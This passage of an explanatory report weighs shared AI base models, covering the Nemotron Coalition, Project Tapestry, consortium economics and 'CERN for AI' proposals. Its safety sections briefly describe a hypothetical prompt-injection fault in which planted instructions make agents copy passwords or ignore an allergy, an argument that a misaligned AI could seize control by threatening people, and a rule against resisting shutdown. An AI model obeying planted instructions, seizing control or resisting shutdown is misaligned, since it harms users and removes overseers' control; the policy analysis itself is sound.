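# A shared base model for AI labs: the arguments for building one together, and the risks of depending on it

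## What a shared base model is

A shared base model is a large AI model that several organisations jointly pay for, build or maintain, and that each uses to make its own models. The best-known developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead train their main models from scratch and keep them private. But some smaller developers, other companies and public institutes support pooling the expensive first part of the work, and in 2026 two groups set out to try it. The chipmaker NVIDIA leads one of them, the Nemotron Coalition. The other is Project Tapestry, a programme of the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations.

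### How a model is made

Mechanically, a language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside the calculation. They are learned in training and determine what the model does. NVIDIA's technical description, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*, covers a fairly small model that still has roughly 30 billion weights, which is what "30B" stands for.

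Training begins with random weights. Software runs real text through the model, measures the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights very slightly to raise that probability. After trillions of tokens, the predictions become good. In symbols, training adjusts the weights W to minimize the total of −log P(next token | text so far, W). This first and broadest stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. NVIDIA pretrained its Lightning model on a mixture of crawled and synthetic (machine-made) data covering code, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

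A base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. If a user types "What is the capital of Mongolia?", it may answer, or it may add four more quiz questions, because web pages with one quiz question often have others. Post-training is all the later training that gives a base model its manner, its rules and its skills as an assistant or agent (a program that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools). Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. NVIDIA's examples included coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

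A derivative is any model made by training a base model further. Post-training usually changes the same numbers that pretraining set. A model has no separate part for rules or good manners that a developer could move into another model, and much of the argument over shared bases stems from this.

### One base, two labs

Two hypothetical labs, Aster and Birch, helped pay for a base model with 100 billion weights. Aster sells a coding agent to software companies. Birch makes an assistant for nurses in rural Indian clinics. Both labs start with the same file of weights, W.

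Aster spends some months on reinforcement learning. The model tries to repair faulty programs, automatic tests score the attempts, and the engineers add a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes anything. Birch starts with more pretraining, on medical texts in Hindi and Tamil, and then fine-tunes the model on answers that doctors wrote, including a rule to send anyone with chest pain to a hospital. At the end each lab has weights of its own:

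- Aster's model = W + A
- Birch's model = W + B

Here A and B are updates. Each lists the changes that a member's own training makes to the weights, one for each of the 100 billion weights, and many of these changes are tiny.

The two labs share W, along with the model's architecture, its way of splitting text into tokens, the facts and gaps in its pretraining data, and any leanings that data left behind. They do not share A or B, the data behind those updates, or their customers. A nurse who tried both products would probably not guess that they were related.

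Now suppose the pretraining data contained a false claim, repeated on thousands of web pages, that two common medicines are safe to take together. Birch's doctors may well notice the error and train it out of Birch's model. Aster has no reason to look for it, and one day its agent writes the error into a pharmacy's software. If the builders of the base had corrected the claim before they distributed W, both products would have been right without any extra work by either lab.

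The labs can keep A and B to themselves or send them back to the base's maintainer, who combines them into a new version, W plus some mixture of A and B, and gives it to everyone. This is called merging. The simplest mixture is a plain average, which may or may not work well. Aster can also stop taking new versions and continue from its own copy, which creates a fork.

### Four degrees of sharing

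People use "sharing a model" to describe arrangements that require very different things of the participants. This section distinguishes four of them.

| Degree | Who pays | Who decides | What flows back to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open release | One developer | That developer | Nothing, unless users volunteer it |
| 2. Joint training run | Several organisations, in money, computing, data or staff time | The sponsors together, or the one that runs the training | Data, tests and advice |
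| 3. Returned updates | Each member for its own training, all of them for the common core | A joint body that accepts or refuses updates | Trained weights |
| 4. Joint laboratory | Governments or companies, through one budget | The laboratory's governing body | Nothing needs to, as nobody develops separately |

Open releases are common. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build an open model family, distinguishes open weights, which anyone may download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Permissive licences let people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the notice, while Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to it. Nobody can recall weights after release, as *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* (Shivam)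 points out, so users can keep running a model even if its developer withdraws it. But they have no say over the next version and no assurance that one will come. In *Project Tapestry* (AI Alliance, 2026), Yann LeCun, the Alliance's chief science adviser, complains that most of the world downloads the result while almost no one shapes the process.

A joint training run lets more organisations take part in that process. NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral AI had already done one on a small scale. NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-12B-Base* presents the resulting base, which has 12 billion weights, as the two companies' joint work. The Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in March, is a larger attempt. Its eight founding members include Mistral, the search company Perplexity and Cursor, which makes coding tools. Mistral and NVIDIA were to develop the first base together on NVIDIA's cloud.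 The members would contribute data, evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and expertise, mainly for post-training and continued development. The announcement describes these contributions in some detail but does not mention giving members a vote on the design.

So NVIDIA is the dominant party in this joint run, perhaps increasingly so. In December it listed Mistral, Baseten, H Company, NAVER, Nous Research and Perplexity as partners that supply datasets, records of agents at work, training environments and expertise. It is unclear from this how much of the pretraining Mistral shares. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* plays down the co-authorship. It says the coalition mostly builds momentum for open models by giving many companies a stake in them, and that the models' success would keep NVIDIA's hardware and software at the centre of the industry.

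Lambert would like an effort that depends less on one firm. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he treats the coalition as NVIDIA's attempt to use its own money to start what will eventually have to become a consortium with many funders. A company might then contribute a tenth of the cost of a leading model, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return, it would get early access to the models or some influence over choices such as their sizes. He admits that his instinct is to expect such a consortium to fail.

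Project Tapestry is the closest example of a shared base model whose members send back updates. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes the cycle its planners discussed in Paris in May. Members receive the base and continue training it on their own data, under their own control. They can then send back the change in weights. The project reviews these changes, merges them into a new base, and sends that base to the members. Members can handle tuning for a language or an industry, safety work and deployment themselves, and they control the models they derive from the base.

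Joint runs and returned updates are less distinct in practice than in the table. The Paris workshop considered four kinds of data, and one member could plausibly have all of them: data that anyone may share, data that the consortium may train on but not pass on, data that stays on the member's machines while only an update leaves, and data that goes into a derivative the consortium never sees.

The AI Alliance plans to have a board of representatives from the major contributors govern Tapestry, with a non-profit research organisation as host. Members bring their own computing. Funding for the core is less settled. The AI Alliance would attempt frontier scale, the scale of the most capable current models, only if it can find enough computing, data and capital.

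A joint laboratory is the most far-reaching arrangement, since it replaces separate development altogether. People usually call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. Joint laboratories and open releases are useful comparisons, but neither is quite a shared base model, because an open release has a single owner and a joint laboratory leaves no separate labs to share a model. The arrangements in dispute are the joint training run and the return of updates.

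### Where things stand

The jointly built bases of 2026 come from open-model developers, companies and public institutes, and most are early or unfinished. Tapestry reported its first result on 1 September, after organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models together across four sites by exchanging weights but not training data. Its roadmap lists a small first base model due by the end of the year and nothing at frontier scale before the summer of 2027. Until the project can train its own bases, it will adopt an existing open-weights model, according to AI Alliance's technical website, *Project Tapestry*. Its first shared versions will therefore be built on another developer's pretraining, including any faults in it. NVIDIA expects to release Nemotron 4 Super, the first model to draw on the coalition's contributions, in early 2027.

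Public institutes have made more progress within the public sector. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Mozilla's figures also show that, on 1 September, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of test results, and open models held the next four.

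OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to neither project, and as of early December 2026 no plan for the three to share weights with one another had appeared in the news. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but these are separate from their flagship models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the leading labs do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate theirs. In July, Google and OpenAI backed an open letter from NVIDIA against blanket restrictions on open weights, but Shivam reports that neither joined the alliance NVIDIA then formed to develop and share security tools.

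The three labs cooperate in areas other than building a base model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they exchange information about attempts to copy their models, which is meant to keep those models separate from everyone else's. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they also want to launch a safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*, Google's cloud business agreed in October to sell access to OpenAI's models, but this is a deal to distribute finished products. A shared base among the three labs remains hypothetical, so evidence on how one would behave has to come from smaller projects and experiments.

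Views on the idea fall roughly into three camps. Some people want a shared base because it would save money and make its members less dependent on a few closed labs. Others want it for safety, so that many products rest on one carefully built and inspected model with consistent values. A third camp prefers several separate bases, because it worries that models built on the same base may fail together and that whoever controls the base would have too much power. Much of the disagreement is about questions that people can at least try to answer: how much of a lab's spending a shared base would remove, whether updates from different members can be merged without degrading one another, how often models built on one base make the same mistakes, how much damage a corrupted base would do, and who would pay for it and govern it within competition law. Another question is whether values in the base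 survive each member's tuning. If tuning easily removes them, the safety camp loses much of its case, but its critics also have less reason to fear that one group's values would become permanent.

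## The case from cost and independence

People who support a shared base model because it would save money worry about supply as much as price. A company that builds hospital software on another developer's free model needs that developer to release a new one next year, and the developer has no obligation to do so.

Nathan Lambert makes this case most fully in an April 2026 essay in Interconnects. The essay grew out of a conversation with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, a lab that builds fully open models.

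### Lambert's argument

Lambert starts with the cost of training a model near the frontier, which is rising from millions of dollars to billions. He assumes that models will keep improving, because labs are scaling up every stage of training and have begun to use AI to improve AI. If progress stalled, an old open model would stay useful for longer, and his argument would be much less urgent.

As the cost of building a model rises, giving it away becomes harder to justify. A lab that publishes its best model hands rivals something it could have sold, and the work takes money and attention from products that earn revenue now. Lambert points to Meta, which shifted its focus away from its open Llama models, and to prominent departures from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, and Ai2, an American non-profit institute. He expects three Chinese startups that publish strong models, Moonshot AI, MiniMax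 and Z.ai, to face this pressure first. He expects many firms, including OpenAI and Google, to keep releasing smaller open models that customers can tune for narrow jobs, but fewer and fewer companies to release fully open models close to the frontier.

More companies are relying on open weights. The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* links the growing interest to rising AI bills and to cheap Chinese models that come close to the best American ones. Companies also can't count on having access to closed models. Lambert gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not generally available when he wrote and that he thought might never be.

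So demand grows while fewer companies can afford to meet it, and he proposes that companies share the cost. Few can spend billions on a training run, but he thinks many would pay a tenth or a fiftieth of that as members of a consortium. For example, if a run cost $2 billion, those shares would be $200 million and $40 million.

The supply of strong open models had not dried up by the end of 2026, and Tom's Hardware describes the leading Chinese open models as often just a few months behind closed Western ones. But eight months is not much of a test of Lambert's forecast, which he said would take years to become obvious. The conditions in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 may be an early sign of the commercial pressure he describes.

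It is less clear that companies that want open models would pay for them. If the consortium publishes its weights, a company can wait and download them for free. Lambert answers that members would get early access and influence over the design. Those benefits might be worth $40 million to a company that needs a model small enough to run on a hospital's own servers, but they are probably worth much less to one that would be happy with whatever model the consortium releases.

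Lambert himself raises a further objection, about engineering. Training a model is complex and takes a lot of focus. The team has to make every part of the process fit together and pursue its own vision, whereas a consortium is under pressure to serve every possible user. Of the two hypothetical labs from the previous section, Aster wants a base model that is strong at code, while Birch wants more Hindi and Tamil, and perhaps a smaller model that runs on cheap machines in a clinic. With a fixed computing budget, every extra page of Tamil in pretraining leaves less room for code. One lab with one boss can settle this quickly, but fifty paying members have to negotiate it, along with hundreds of similar choices.

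Lambert still calls a consortium inevitable, because he expects the need for open models and the economic pressure to overcome these difficulties. This prediction is the least supported part of his argument. A strong need gives companies a reason to try, but they could still produce a mediocre model that few of them use.

For now much depends on NVIDIA, which Lambert considers best placed to support open models in the near term because they help it sell chips. He gives three reasons why it might pull back:

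- Its Nemotron models could do so well that they compete with NVIDIA's biggest customers.
- NVIDIA could lose ground in chips, and with it the spare cash that pays for the models. He imagines a 2031 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rich enough to build their own chips.
- NVIDIA could succeed beyond its original goals, keep its chips for itself and try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a closed model.

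Two of these follow from success, so members can't protect themselves just by helping to make Nemotron good.

### The Nemotron Coalition

NVIDIA announced the coalition on 16 March 2026 at its GTC conference in San Jose. The table shows what NVIDIA expected from each of the eight founding members.

| Founding member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skill with several kinds of media |
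| Cursor | Coding tools | Test data and performance requirements from real use |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use and long tasks |
| Mistral AI | Language models | Joint development of the first base |
| Perplexity | AI search | Model-development expertise |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Voice and language models for India | Language coverage and local culture |
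| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and a tuning platform | Collaboration on data |

The members' listed contributions include no money, and the training runs on NVIDIA's own cloud. Members save because NVIDIA covers the main cost, not because each pays Lambert's tenth or fiftieth of it. NVIDIA can do this only as long as the project suits its business.

Members gave somewhat different reasons for joining. Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs said that independent partners could reach the necessary scale together. Misha Laskin of Reflection did not want a few to control the foundation of AI, and Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam wanted models that work in every language. All of them can keep developing their own models. At a panel during the same conference, Mira Murati of Thinking Machines argued that large labs could not do all the necessary research by themselves, according to *The Future of AI Is Open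 and Proprietary* by NVIDIA vice-president Kari Briski. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the future would have both open and closed models. Partners made these statements on NVIDIA's stage, so they are better evidence of what the members hope for than of what the coalition can deliver.

By early June, new members included the Korean internet company NAVER, the agent developer H Company and the open-model group Nous Research. Prime Intellect joined that month and contributed more than 2,500 reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings with a way to score the result (Prime Intellect, 2026). It publishes its contributions under open licences, so outsiders can use them too.

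Prime Intellect also claims that turning a capable base model into an agent that reliably finishes its work is now harder than pretraining. If so, the coalition is pooling the right things, but the case for a consortium that shares only pretraining is weaker, since each member would still have to do the harder part alone.

In December NVIDIA added the security companies ReversingLabs and Veracode, along with Applied Compute, Cartesia, Cognition, Databricks, Inferact and RadixArk. Baseten was also listed as a partner by then. At least 21 organisations had joined since March.

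The coalition had not yet released its base model. In August, The Indian Express relayed a report in The Information that Nemotron 4's final training was unfinished. Employees expected the largest version to have at least a trillion weights and thought the model might be ready by late autumn. NVIDIA confirmed neither point, and only later set a date of early 2027 for Nemotron 4 Super, the first version. It released other models in the meantime, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August, but it ties the coalition's work to Nemotron 4. The company says Nemotron 4 Super combines frontier accuracy on agent tasks with up to five times the speed. As Tom's Hardware points out, outsiders cannot check such claims before the release.

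According to NVIDIA, some of what the members learned has gone back into the base as training material. Of the contributions it lists, the records of agents at work are closest to the feedback that supporters of a shared base have in mind. For example, if Perplexity's search agent kept mistaking old prices for current ones and its engineers fixed the problem, records of the corrected searches could teach the next Nemotron model to avoid the mistake, and every other member would benefit.

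NVIDIA names only two of the eight founders, Mistral and Perplexity, among the suppliers of this material, although it doesn't present the list as complete. It also does not mention members sending back trained weights. In its examples of companies training Nemotron further, the improvements stay with those companies. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Rockwell Automation and Salesforce, for instance, reported accuracy gains of up to 60% after post-training Nemotron models on their own data. Keeping such data private is an advantage for the customer, as NVIDIA says, but it means the data doesn't improve the base model.

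The coalition's members gain some independence because they can keep any weights NVIDIA releases, but they have no guarantee of a next version. In August Briski said companies and countries need a foundation they can rely on "from one generation to the next". Yet the legal notice under NVIDIA's March announcement leaves the development, release and timing of the products to NVIDIA's sole discretion. Listed companies routinely print such notices, so this one is no sign of bad faith, but it does describe the members' position accurately.

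### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry's planners treat this problem as central. Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect and the head of the AI company Aitomatic, calls their principle "anti-capture". In AI Alliance's account of the Paris workshop, he explains that no participant should lose what it has because another party changed its strategy. He wants the technical design to protect members, since contracts and promises may not. If the project collapsed, a member would still have a working model of its own and the data and computing power to train it further.

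Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues more broadly that AI is becoming infrastructure, and that infrastructure tends to become open over time. In his statement for the April launch, published by the AI Alliance, he cited open science and open-source software as precedents and argued that a handful of private companies should not control something so basic to how people get information.

The Linux operating system is a good example of infrastructure that competing companies maintain together. But power grids and telephone networks are infrastructure too, and most have owners who decide what to build. Governments generally regulated those owners rather than opening the networks to contributors. Linux also differs from a frontier model in cost, because a volunteer with a laptop can fix a bug in Linux but can't pretrain a frontier model.

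Lambert and LeCun want much the same thing but expect different outcomes. Lambert thinks the profits from leading models will push companies to keep them closed, so open models will need a new source of money. LeCun expects openness to win out as the technology becomes common infrastructure. His wording was more cautious by June, when AI Alliance (2026) quoted him calling Tapestry "a test of whether frontier AI can be built as open infrastructure".

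The AI Alliance bases its own argument on sovereignty, by which it means the ability of a country, company or community to shape and run AI according to its own laws, languages and needs. The planners in Paris claimed that sovereignty means little without frontier performance. If a government fully controls a national model that is much worse than the leading foreign ones, officials and citizens will use the foreign ones anyway. By this reasoning, a country that acts alone can either depend on an outside lab or build a weak model of its own. Pooling data, computing and talent with others is supposed to give it a third choice.

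This is fairly convincing for general assistants, where people can switch with a few clicks, but less so for specialised work. AI Alliance's technical website argues that people will not use models that do badly in their language, legal setting or field. That is probably true, but a model can do well in those areas without being the best in the world at mathematics or programming. A clinic in Tamil Nadu, for example, might reasonably prefer a model that understands its patients' language well to one that is better at mathematics. So members may need frontier performance in fewer areas than the slogan suggests.

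Tapestry is counting largely on data to reach the frontier. Closed labs have already trained on enormous amounts of public web text. At the workshop, Michitaka Tsuda of Japan's IPA, a government-backed technology agency, argued that much of the world's most valuable data sits inside organisations, which often can't move it to a central training site for legal or commercial reasons. Tapestry would let them train on it where it is. The project has not yet trained a base model that could show whether such data can make up for a smaller computing budget, so this remains unknown.

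The plan partly addresses Lambert's objection about focus. Members can contribute from anywhere, but a central team combines their work, and the June announcement describes a base that the project develops centrally. In Paris, Ayah Bdeir of Current AI, which funds public-interest AI, compared the effort to a potluck, where each guest brings something different. The comparison is imperfect, because the members' contributions have to be combined into a single model. Antoine Bosselut, who presented the Swiss public model Apertus, warned that a coalition needs a reason to exist beyond producing another model, and must manage expectations carefully and build data and testing systems that will last for a second and third model.

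Tapestry itself is much smaller than the coalition behind it. AI Alliance names eight organisations in the project's consortium:

- BharatGen, India's government-backed model programme
- Monash University in Australia
- Stony Brook University in the United States
- Flower Labs, which makes software for training across separate sites
- Aitomatic
- OpenMined, which works on privacy
- Common Crawl, which publishes a large archive of web pages
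- the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators

OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA joined for the stage of work planned for September to November. Common Crawl (2026) offered its experience of working with language communities to widen the range of languages in its data. In June, BharatGen agreed to help lead the work on distributed training, which is one of the more concrete commitments. Vietnam's involvement at national level is less definite. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) says that talks with Vietnam's leaders in September "affirmed an intention to collaborate" on a national model, but gives no sum of money or amount of computing.

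The governing structure is also unfinished. The AI Alliance promised its board of contributors in April, and the roadmap places the first version of the project's governance and legal entity in the stage that began in September. The launch announcement described the project's host as a 501(c)(3), the US tax-exempt status for charities and research bodies, but a notice on the AI Alliance's website says that the non-profit AI Alliance Community's application for that status is still pending.

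The roadmap published by AI Alliance runs as follows:

| Date | Planned work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | First sponsors and agreements, technical demonstrations, steering committee | Complete on 1 September |
| September 2026 | Training platform for many sites, first legal and data rules, initial governance | Under way |
| End of 2026 | Small base model trained from scratch, first derivatives | Planned |
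| First half of 2027 | Larger runs, use by industry and government | Planned |
| Summer 2027 or later | Attempt at frontier scale | Depends on computing, data and capital |

The main result so far is the joint training run reported in September, which was far below frontier scale. At the launch, the AI Alliance said that the science was ready and only coordination remained. That now seems too optimistic, since the first trials also had technical problems, partly because the sites had unequal hardware.

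The money may be harder to find than Anthony Annunziata, who chairs the AI Alliance, implied at the Paris workshop. He said the main challenge was to design the collaboration, because the institutions in the room already held significant data, computing, talent and funding. But every stage of the roadmap depends partly on funding and computing, and the roadmap includes no estimate of how much of either a frontier attempt would need. By the AI Alliance's own reasoning, that attempt matters most, because users would ignore the models that members control if the shared base fell well short of the frontier.

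## The case from safety and consistent values

Tapestry's planners want every member to be free to go its own way, but people who favour pooled development for safety reasons often want fewer groups building the most powerful models, under tighter control. They worry less about who can afford a model than about somebody building a disastrous one. Most of them argue for a joint laboratory, so anyone who wants a shared base on safety grounds has to borrow arguments made for a laboratory.

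### Brundage's CERN for AI

*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a post by Miles Brundage from around the end of 2024, sets out one such plan in detail. Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on policy. The plan, which he calls a "CERN for AI", is for a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies pool their resources to develop AI securely, safely and in the interest of the whole world.

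He gives two practical reasons. First, the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each now help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Second, a project with a long lead could slow down when it needed more time for safety, which is hard for companies that are nearly level.

The plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Companies and governments design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
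2. They pool their safety work and agree on a plan for building more capable systems.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and secret training methods to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, partly as weaker versions of the AI.

Security comes first because Brundage expects that whatever the project builds without it will be stolen. In the second step, rival companies would reconcile their safety policies and attack each other's models to find weaknesses. They would pool what makes models more capable only after that, and would concentrate on one system or a few. Commitments could grow gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3%.

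This plan is mostly for a joint laboratory that gives away some of its results, but it resembles a shared base in that several organisations support one frontier effort and many others get models from it. Brundage does not want to replace private companies entirely, and he would consider openly releasing some weights, which anyone could then tune. But most users would get remote access or a weaker model, perhaps one distilled from the best, and the plan includes no way for them to send improvements back.

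Brundage isn't sure the plan is the right one, and he leaves open how companies would make money from the results. In the same post he said he might start an organisation to work on the idea and related problems, such as how sceptical outsiders could verify that a system is safe. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), he has led AVERI, which works on outside audits of AI companies, since its launch in January 2026.

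Other proposals use the CERN label, or a similar one, for rather different things. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes something closer to a shared base. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary in *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), one facility would run frontier training and share the resulting models with others under the supervision of an international agency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues for centralised development by the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than projects led by big technology companies or single states. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is a blueprint for a research institution. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a collaboration between governments,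 though the group does not plan to continue most of that work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has expressed some sympathy for labs working together, though his remarks fall well short of an offer to share weights. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying at Davos in January that he would probably support a pause if all the other big companies were willing. He added that he had always dreamed labs would collaborate scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

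*Should there be just one western AGI project*, an essay from Forethought, leans against a single project but makes the suggestion closest to a shared base. To limit such a project's power if governments create one anyway, the essay suggests that the project could do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they could tune and sell.

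Brundage and Belfield argue for centralised development, and neither supports a base that separate labs maintain together. Lambert, LeCun and the AI Alliance do support one, but mainly for reasons of cost and independence.

### Fewer draws from the urn

In a comment on the Forethought essay, Aaron Scher argues that more AGI projects mean a greater chance that somebody builds a misaligned system, one that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems, without knowing which kind will come out. More projects mean more draws, so the risk rises even if the projects are not racing each other, although racing makes it worse.

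One of the argument's premises is that a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can prevent. Scher believes this because he thinks humanity is easier to destroy than to protect, since people die easily and a powerful AI could probably gain control by threatening a small number of them. He thinks that if one lab built an aligned AGI three months before another built a misaligned one, the head start would not help much.

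The attempts also have to be at least partly independent. If every lab's AGI were certain to turn out the same way, a second one would add no new danger of this kind, so the benefit of fewer attempts depends on how correlated their failures are. Finally, somebody must be able to stop further attempts. Scher wants a controlled process in which each system is inspected and the aligned ones are used for safety research before anyone builds another.

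This argument fits a joint laboratory much better than a shared base. Suppose Aster and Birch, the two hypothetical labs, take the same base W and each train it for months with reinforcement learning. They have cut pretraining runs from two to one, but they still do two rounds of post-training, and either could produce a dangerous system. A shared base reduces the number of chances to produce one only if the danger arises mainly in pretraining, or if the maintainer's tests would catch it there.

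Scher similarly argues that having several projects gives thieves several targets, some with weaker security than others. A shared base could make this worse if every member holds a copy of the weights, because a thief would only need to steal from the least secure member.

One of the essay's authors objected that more projects also mean more chances of success. A single responsible lab might find and share a way to align powerful AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to misaligned systems, or show its rivals that safe practices can be profitable. Scher estimated that, if these happened, they would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk. But he doubted that companies would share valuable secrets, and he thought the evidence would be unclear.

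The author guessed that the good example would matter more for the next few years, and that this could reverse once AI was powerful enough to design weapons that end the world. That division seems reasonable. Having several attempts is useful while people can survive the damage from a bad system and learn from it, but if the first bad system is fatal, Scher is right to want as few attempts as possible. Neither the author nor Scher can tell in advance when that change will come.

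### One object of study

Safety researchers outside the leading AI companies often can't examine the most advanced models. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Brundage wrote that, at the time, people did this work either on open models somewhat behind the frontier or inside the companies that owned the best ones. He expects a joint project to give the world's researchers a clear set of frontier systems to study, on site or through specially designed interfaces.

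A shared base could offer much the same thing. Suppose a team in Bangalore discovers an internal signal that appears when W is about to invent a fact. Aster and Birch would have a decent chance of finding that signal in their own models, because those models are modified versions of W. If the labs had pretrained separately, the discovery might be a useful hint, but each lab would have to search from the beginning.

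This assumes that the members' own training leaves much of the base's inner workings in place, which heavy reinforcement learning might not do. It also assumes that outside researchers get access to both the base and some of the derivatives, since a problem that Aster introduced in A will not show up in W.

But researchers who study only one model cannot easily tell its peculiarities from facts about models in general. Geneticists learned a great deal by concentrating on fruit flies, but they could check their findings against mice and people. If nearly everybody worked on W, a method for detecting lies might depend on some accident of how W's builders trained it, and researchers might find out only when a different model appeared.

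The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Most labs already build their language models on the transformer design and train them on a lot of the same web text, so many research methods work on more than one lab's models. Researchers could also agree to concentrate on an existing open-weights model, which wouldn't require an agreement between OpenAI and Google, though they would not be studying frontier models.

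### Repairing a fault once

Suppose that W tends to obey instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Someone could plant a line in a piece of software that tells Aster's agent to copy passwords, or a line in a referral letter that tells Birch's medical assistant to ignore an allergy. With separately trained models, each lab would have to discover and fix this for itself. With a shared base, the maintainer can fix it once and distribute a repaired version:

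- Old base = W
- Repaired base = W + R

Here R is the change in weights that repairs the fault. Everyone who builds on the new base benefits, including small members that would never have found the fault. For a clinic with two engineers, this could be the most valuable part of the arrangement. The argument holds only if the fault is in the base, the maintainer can remove it without damaging something else, and the members adopt the new version.

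The labs may not adopt the repair. Aster's product runs on W + A, so publishing W + R doesn't change it. Aster could add the repair to its own weights to get W + A + R, but A and R may interfere with each other. Or it could start from the new base and repeat its post-training, which took months the first time. Either way, it would have to retest the product, and customers who have built their software around the old model's behavior might complain. Birch would need its doctors to recheck the medical answers. Each lab might decide that a filter for suspicious documents is good enough.

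Ordinary software has the same problem. Companies often leave security holes open long after the supplier has published a fix, because they fear the update will break something. Publishing the fix may even help attackers for a while, since anyone can compare the two versions to find the flaw in the old one.

A maintainer could avoid the delay by keeping the weights and letting members use the model only over the internet, as Brundage's plan would allow for the most capable AI. The maintainer could then replace the faulty version itself. But members would lose the protection that Tapestry's "anti-capture" principle is supposed to give them, which is the ability to keep their model when the others change course. That ability also lets a member keep using a faulty model.

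### A common minimum standard

The remaining argument for a shared base is that it could come with minimum rules of conduct already trained in. These might require the model to refuse to help build biological weapons, to tell users the truth about being an AI, and not to resist shutdown. Members would add their own rules. Aster's requirement to ask before deleting files makes little sense for Birch, but both could accept the minimum.

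A shared base might also reduce the competitive pressure to make models less cautious. A lab that makes its model more cautious may lose customers to one that does not. If both start from the same cautious base, neither is at a disadvantage unless the other deliberately trains the caution away. The argument depends on whether the caution survives the members' tuning. Brundage himself worries that people outside his project could fine-tune its models to be more harmful.

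Members would also have to agree on the minimum standards. CFG's *CERN for AI* calls for AI that is "aligned with European values", while Brundage wants governments and the public around the world to help write the rules for how AI behaves. A base for a few European countries could have fairly detailed standards, but one for the whole world would probably be limited to a short list.

Labs can negotiate such a list without sharing any weights, and to some extent they have. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay, proposes that governments build on this with binding "red lines" and then an international body to verify them, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argues that a new laboratory trying to catch up would do little for safety, and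 that a merger of the leading labs is unrealistic. The essay also reports that at a summit in India, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for international oversight.

A rule trained into every member's model is stronger than a promise, if the rule lasts. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and the essay calls OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself inadequate. But outsiders may be able to check separate models against a common standard. MINT Research describes a method that Google DeepMind tried with its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's test questions. The collaboration published its method but not the scores. An earlier demonstration by OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used only five rows of biology data and the much older GPT-2 in place of a frontier model.

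## The case for several separate base models

A short list of minimum rules would leave most of a model's behaviour open. Some people want AI systems to differ widely in the behaviour the rules don't cover, and some also want labs to keep building their models separately. People often want both, but AI systems could differ widely without being built separately.

### Many sets of values

In post-training, each leading lab uses a document, often called a constitution, that sets out the values it wants its AI to have. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a 2026 paper from the legal research institute LawAI, proposes that every frontier lab should instead make many different AIs from many different constitutions. It argues that variety lowers risk, increases political legitimacy, creates value of its own, and keeps one set of values from becoming entrenched.

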